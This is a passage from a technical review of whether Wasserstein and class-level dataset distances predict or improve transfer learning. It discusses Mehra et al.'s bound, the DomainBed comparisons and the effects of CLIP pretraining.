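A useful predictor of transfer doesn't have to be an upper bound. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi save time by treating each class as normally distributed, which can only make the distance smaller. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) replaces the full transport problem with many one-dimensional ones, which only require sorting. It reports predictions about as good as those of existing dataset distances, at much greater speed. Neither shortcut would be safe in a guarantee, because underestimating the distance can make the bound invalid.

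If the source and target share no classes, λ* is at least 1, so the bound of Shen and colleagues is vacuous whatever the W1 distance. Yet Goyal and Edwards, who select source classes by W1, report the highest average accuracy in a comparison with six other methods on seven datasets.

### A bound that is worse than guessing but still informative

Mehra, Zhang and Hamm (2023), in *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness*, came closer to testing a class-level Wasserstein bound as a predictor. Their bound limits the loss of a linear classifier after training on the target. Because the exact training data of a large pretrained network is unknown, they measure the distance from a reference dataset such as ImageNet instead.

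The calculation has three steps.

1. Change the class shares of the reference data and assign its classes to the target's classes.
2. Apply a linear map to the reference features to bring them closer to the target.
3. Add up the reweighted reference loss, a penalty for uncertain class assignments, and a Lipschitz constant times W1, where mass may move only between examples with the same label.

An algorithm chooses the changes that make this sum smallest. In most experiments, Mehra and colleagues assigned the classes at random and learned only the linear map, so the distance measured how easily that map could move one set of clusters onto another.

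They call the bound tight, but their results on digits give some reason to doubt this. With features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, the true losses were 2.02 on USPS and 2.20 on MNIST-M. The bounds were 2.46 and 2.48 with MNIST as the reference, and 2.66 and 2.65 with SVHN. A model that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10 percent has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, which is lower than all four bounds. The true losses are probably high because the theorem requires a classifier with a limited slope, which training enforces with a penalty. The MNIST bounds rank the two targets correctly, but the SVHN bounds reverse the order.

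Mehra and colleagues also used the measure to choose among five pretrained networks. To save time, they replaced W1 with differences in means and covariances. A lower value should predict higher accuracy, so a correlation near −1 is best.

| Target images | Correlation, true labels | Correlation, pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | −0.77 | −0.76 |
| Textures | −0.97 | −0.91 |
| Aircraft | −0.72 | −0.16 |

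With five networks, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 in absolute value to be significant at the 5 percent level. With true labels, only the correlation for textures does. LEEP, an older score that compares the target labels with the pretrained network's predictions and doesn't use transport, had a higher average correlation (0.90, against 0.82 in absolute value).

The pseudo-label column shows the circularity discussed in the previous sections. On pets and textures, the adapted reference classifier was accurate, so its pseudo-labels could replace the true labels. On aircraft, the pseudo-labels were not an adequate substitute, and nearly all of the correlation disappeared.

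### Training on a smaller distance

A distance that ranks networks poorly could still be useful as a training signal. The largest controlled comparison among these studies is DomainBed, from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). They built it because earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and tuning. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image collections. They gave each method the same network, the same image alterations during training and 20 random settings per test domain, and repeated the study three times.

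The table gives average accuracy on unseen domains, depending on the data that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used to select the best settings.

| Method | What it aligns | Selected on source domains | Selected on a left-out source domain | Selected on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| DANN | All features together | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Class-conditional DANN | Features within each class | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
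| CORAL | Means and covariances | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | Average kernel features | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any selection rule. Ordinary training also beat the best earlier published results on four collections, including PACS, where it scored 85.7 percent against 84.5. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this came from a larger network, stronger image alterations, careful tuning and, on the rotated digits, more training data. A paper that made these improvements only to its own alignment method would have credited the gain to alignment. *ERM++* (2023) argues that even DomainBed-style comparisons tuned too few settings of ordinary training, and also examines training length, starting weights and regularisation.

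Comparing the two versions of DANN tests class-level alignment directly, because they are otherwise the same. Aligning within classes lowered average accuracy slightly under two selection rules and raised it by 0.5 points under the third. Almost all of that gain came from Colored MNIST, where the relation between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain. On that dataset, class-conditional DANN reached 62.0 percent, compared with 58.3 percent for DANN. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features on which one classifier is best in every domain, reached 70.2 percent. These differences appeared only when settings were selected on the target; with selection on the source domains, every method scored about 52 percent.

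DomainBed tests a harder problem than domain adaptation, because training uses no target data and can only align the source domains with one another. The source domains all have labels, so class-conditional DANN doesn't need pseudo-labels, but nothing guarantees that the unseen domain will be aligned with them. The results therefore don't rule out gains from aligning a network to unlabelled target images.

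Such gains have appeared mainly when researchers deliberately changed the class proportions. The reweighting experiments on generalized label shift give fairly clean evidence that correcting these proportions helps, because the network and the alignment method stayed the same. The DARSA preprint has no experiment that isolates the effect of its class distances.

Newer methods derive additional training losses from theory. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, argue that aligning features is insufficient unless training also aligns the gradients, the changes to the network's weights that each domain calls for. For a loss between 0 and 1, one of their theorems bounds the probability that the loss on a new domain exceeds the average loss over all domains by at least t:

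Pr ≤ √I / (t√2) + 2L*/t.

Here I is the mutual information between features and domain, or how much a feature reveals about the domain it came from, and L* is the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach on these features. If two domains are equally common and the features reveal them perfectly, I is ln 2, or 0.69. For t = 0.1, the first term is then 5.9, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The term drops to 5 percent only when I drops to 0.00005. Dong and colleagues nevertheless report that their method based on this analysis outperforms various baselines on DomainBed. If so, a bound can lead to a good training method even if it is vacuous for any realistic features.

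Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Transferability and Discriminability of Repersentation Learning in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, prove that aligned features and a low source error ensure that the source features separate the classes, but not that the target features do. They therefore add a loss on the target features, together with a relaxed distance that is zero whenever the target lies inside the source. They report better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks. As with DARSA, we can't tell from the complete method's accuracy how much the distance contributed.

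### What pretraining changes

The theorems compare the target with the labelled source, but a network pretrained on hundreds of millions of images may already have learned from data much like the target. The distance from source to target then leaves out most of the data the model learned from. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) examined this with a CLIP network and five of the DomainBed datasets.

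They compared two predictors of whether a fine-tuned network classifies a target image correctly, both measured before fine-tuning. The first, the image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data, ignores the label and predicted accuracy only weakly. The second, the image's similarity to a short text naming its true class, such as "a photo of a dog", predicted accuracy strongly, with accuracy close to zero at the lowest similarities and almost perfect at the highest.

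This is the closest any of these studies comes to a direct comparison of a label-blind and a class-aware measure of closeness, and the class-aware one did clearly better. But it had an advantage. CLIP classifies an image by choosing the class name most similar to it, so a high similarity to the true name means the pretrained network was probably already right. The class-aware measure also requires the true label of every target image.

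Teterwak and colleagues then split each collection into images that the pretrained network matched well with their class names and images that it matched poorly. The table gives average accuracy on each part.

| Method | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| Averaging the weights during fine-tuning | 79.8% | 53.0% |
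| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training on all domains, including the target | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CORAL, the only method in the comparison that aligns domains, did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both parts. The methods that helped, including CLIPood, mostly preserve what the network learned in pretraining by averaging weights or penalising changes. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy compared with no fine-tuning, by 8 points on the well-matched images. Teterwak and colleagues used each method's recommended settings and did not tune them all equally, so small differences mean little.

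They placed the dividing line where accuracy begins to rise sharply, which by itself ensures a gap between the two columns. A comparison with a network that also trained on the target domain is more informative. On poorly matched wildlife photographs, CLIPood reached 19.9 percent accuracy and that network reached 83.2 percent. Most of these images are therefore recognisable, but neither pretraining nor fine-tuning on other locations taught CLIPood to recognise them.

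A chest X-ray from a new type of scanner could be in the same position. The split depends on the network, so a hospital would have to find out how well its own model's pretraining covered such images. The distance between the two hospitals' data doesn't measure this.

### When class-level distances have had an advantage

None of the ranking studies compares a marginal and a class-level Wasserstein distance on the same networks and targets, so the case that class-level distances predict transfer better rests on theory and indirect evidence.

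Both favour measures that use labels when class proportions differ between the domains, because a marginal distance then penalises a harmless change and marginal alignment forces errors. These measures also help when the relation between features and labels changes, as in Colored MNIST, but selecting the settings that produced the gain there required target labels. In both situations the measure needs true target labels, or pseudo-labels from a classifier that is already accurate on the target. Without such labels, little of the advantage may remain, as the results for aircraft show.

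On the other DomainBed collections, aligning within classes brought no consistent gain over aligning whole domains. When a hospital compares networks that it trained on the same source, source error predicts transfer better than any of the divergences that Vedantam and colleagues tested. For large pretrained networks, the coverage of the pretraining data may matter more than either kind of distance.

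The effect of tightness itself remains untested. A proper test would compute marginal, class-level and finer subgroup bounds with true target labels for the same networks and shifts, then check whether the ranking improves as the slack shrinks. A test of training would tune the same network equally well on each bound and report both the bound's final value and the accuracy. DomainBed reports only accuracy. Napoli and White also measured the distance after training, but accuracy improved without closer alignment.
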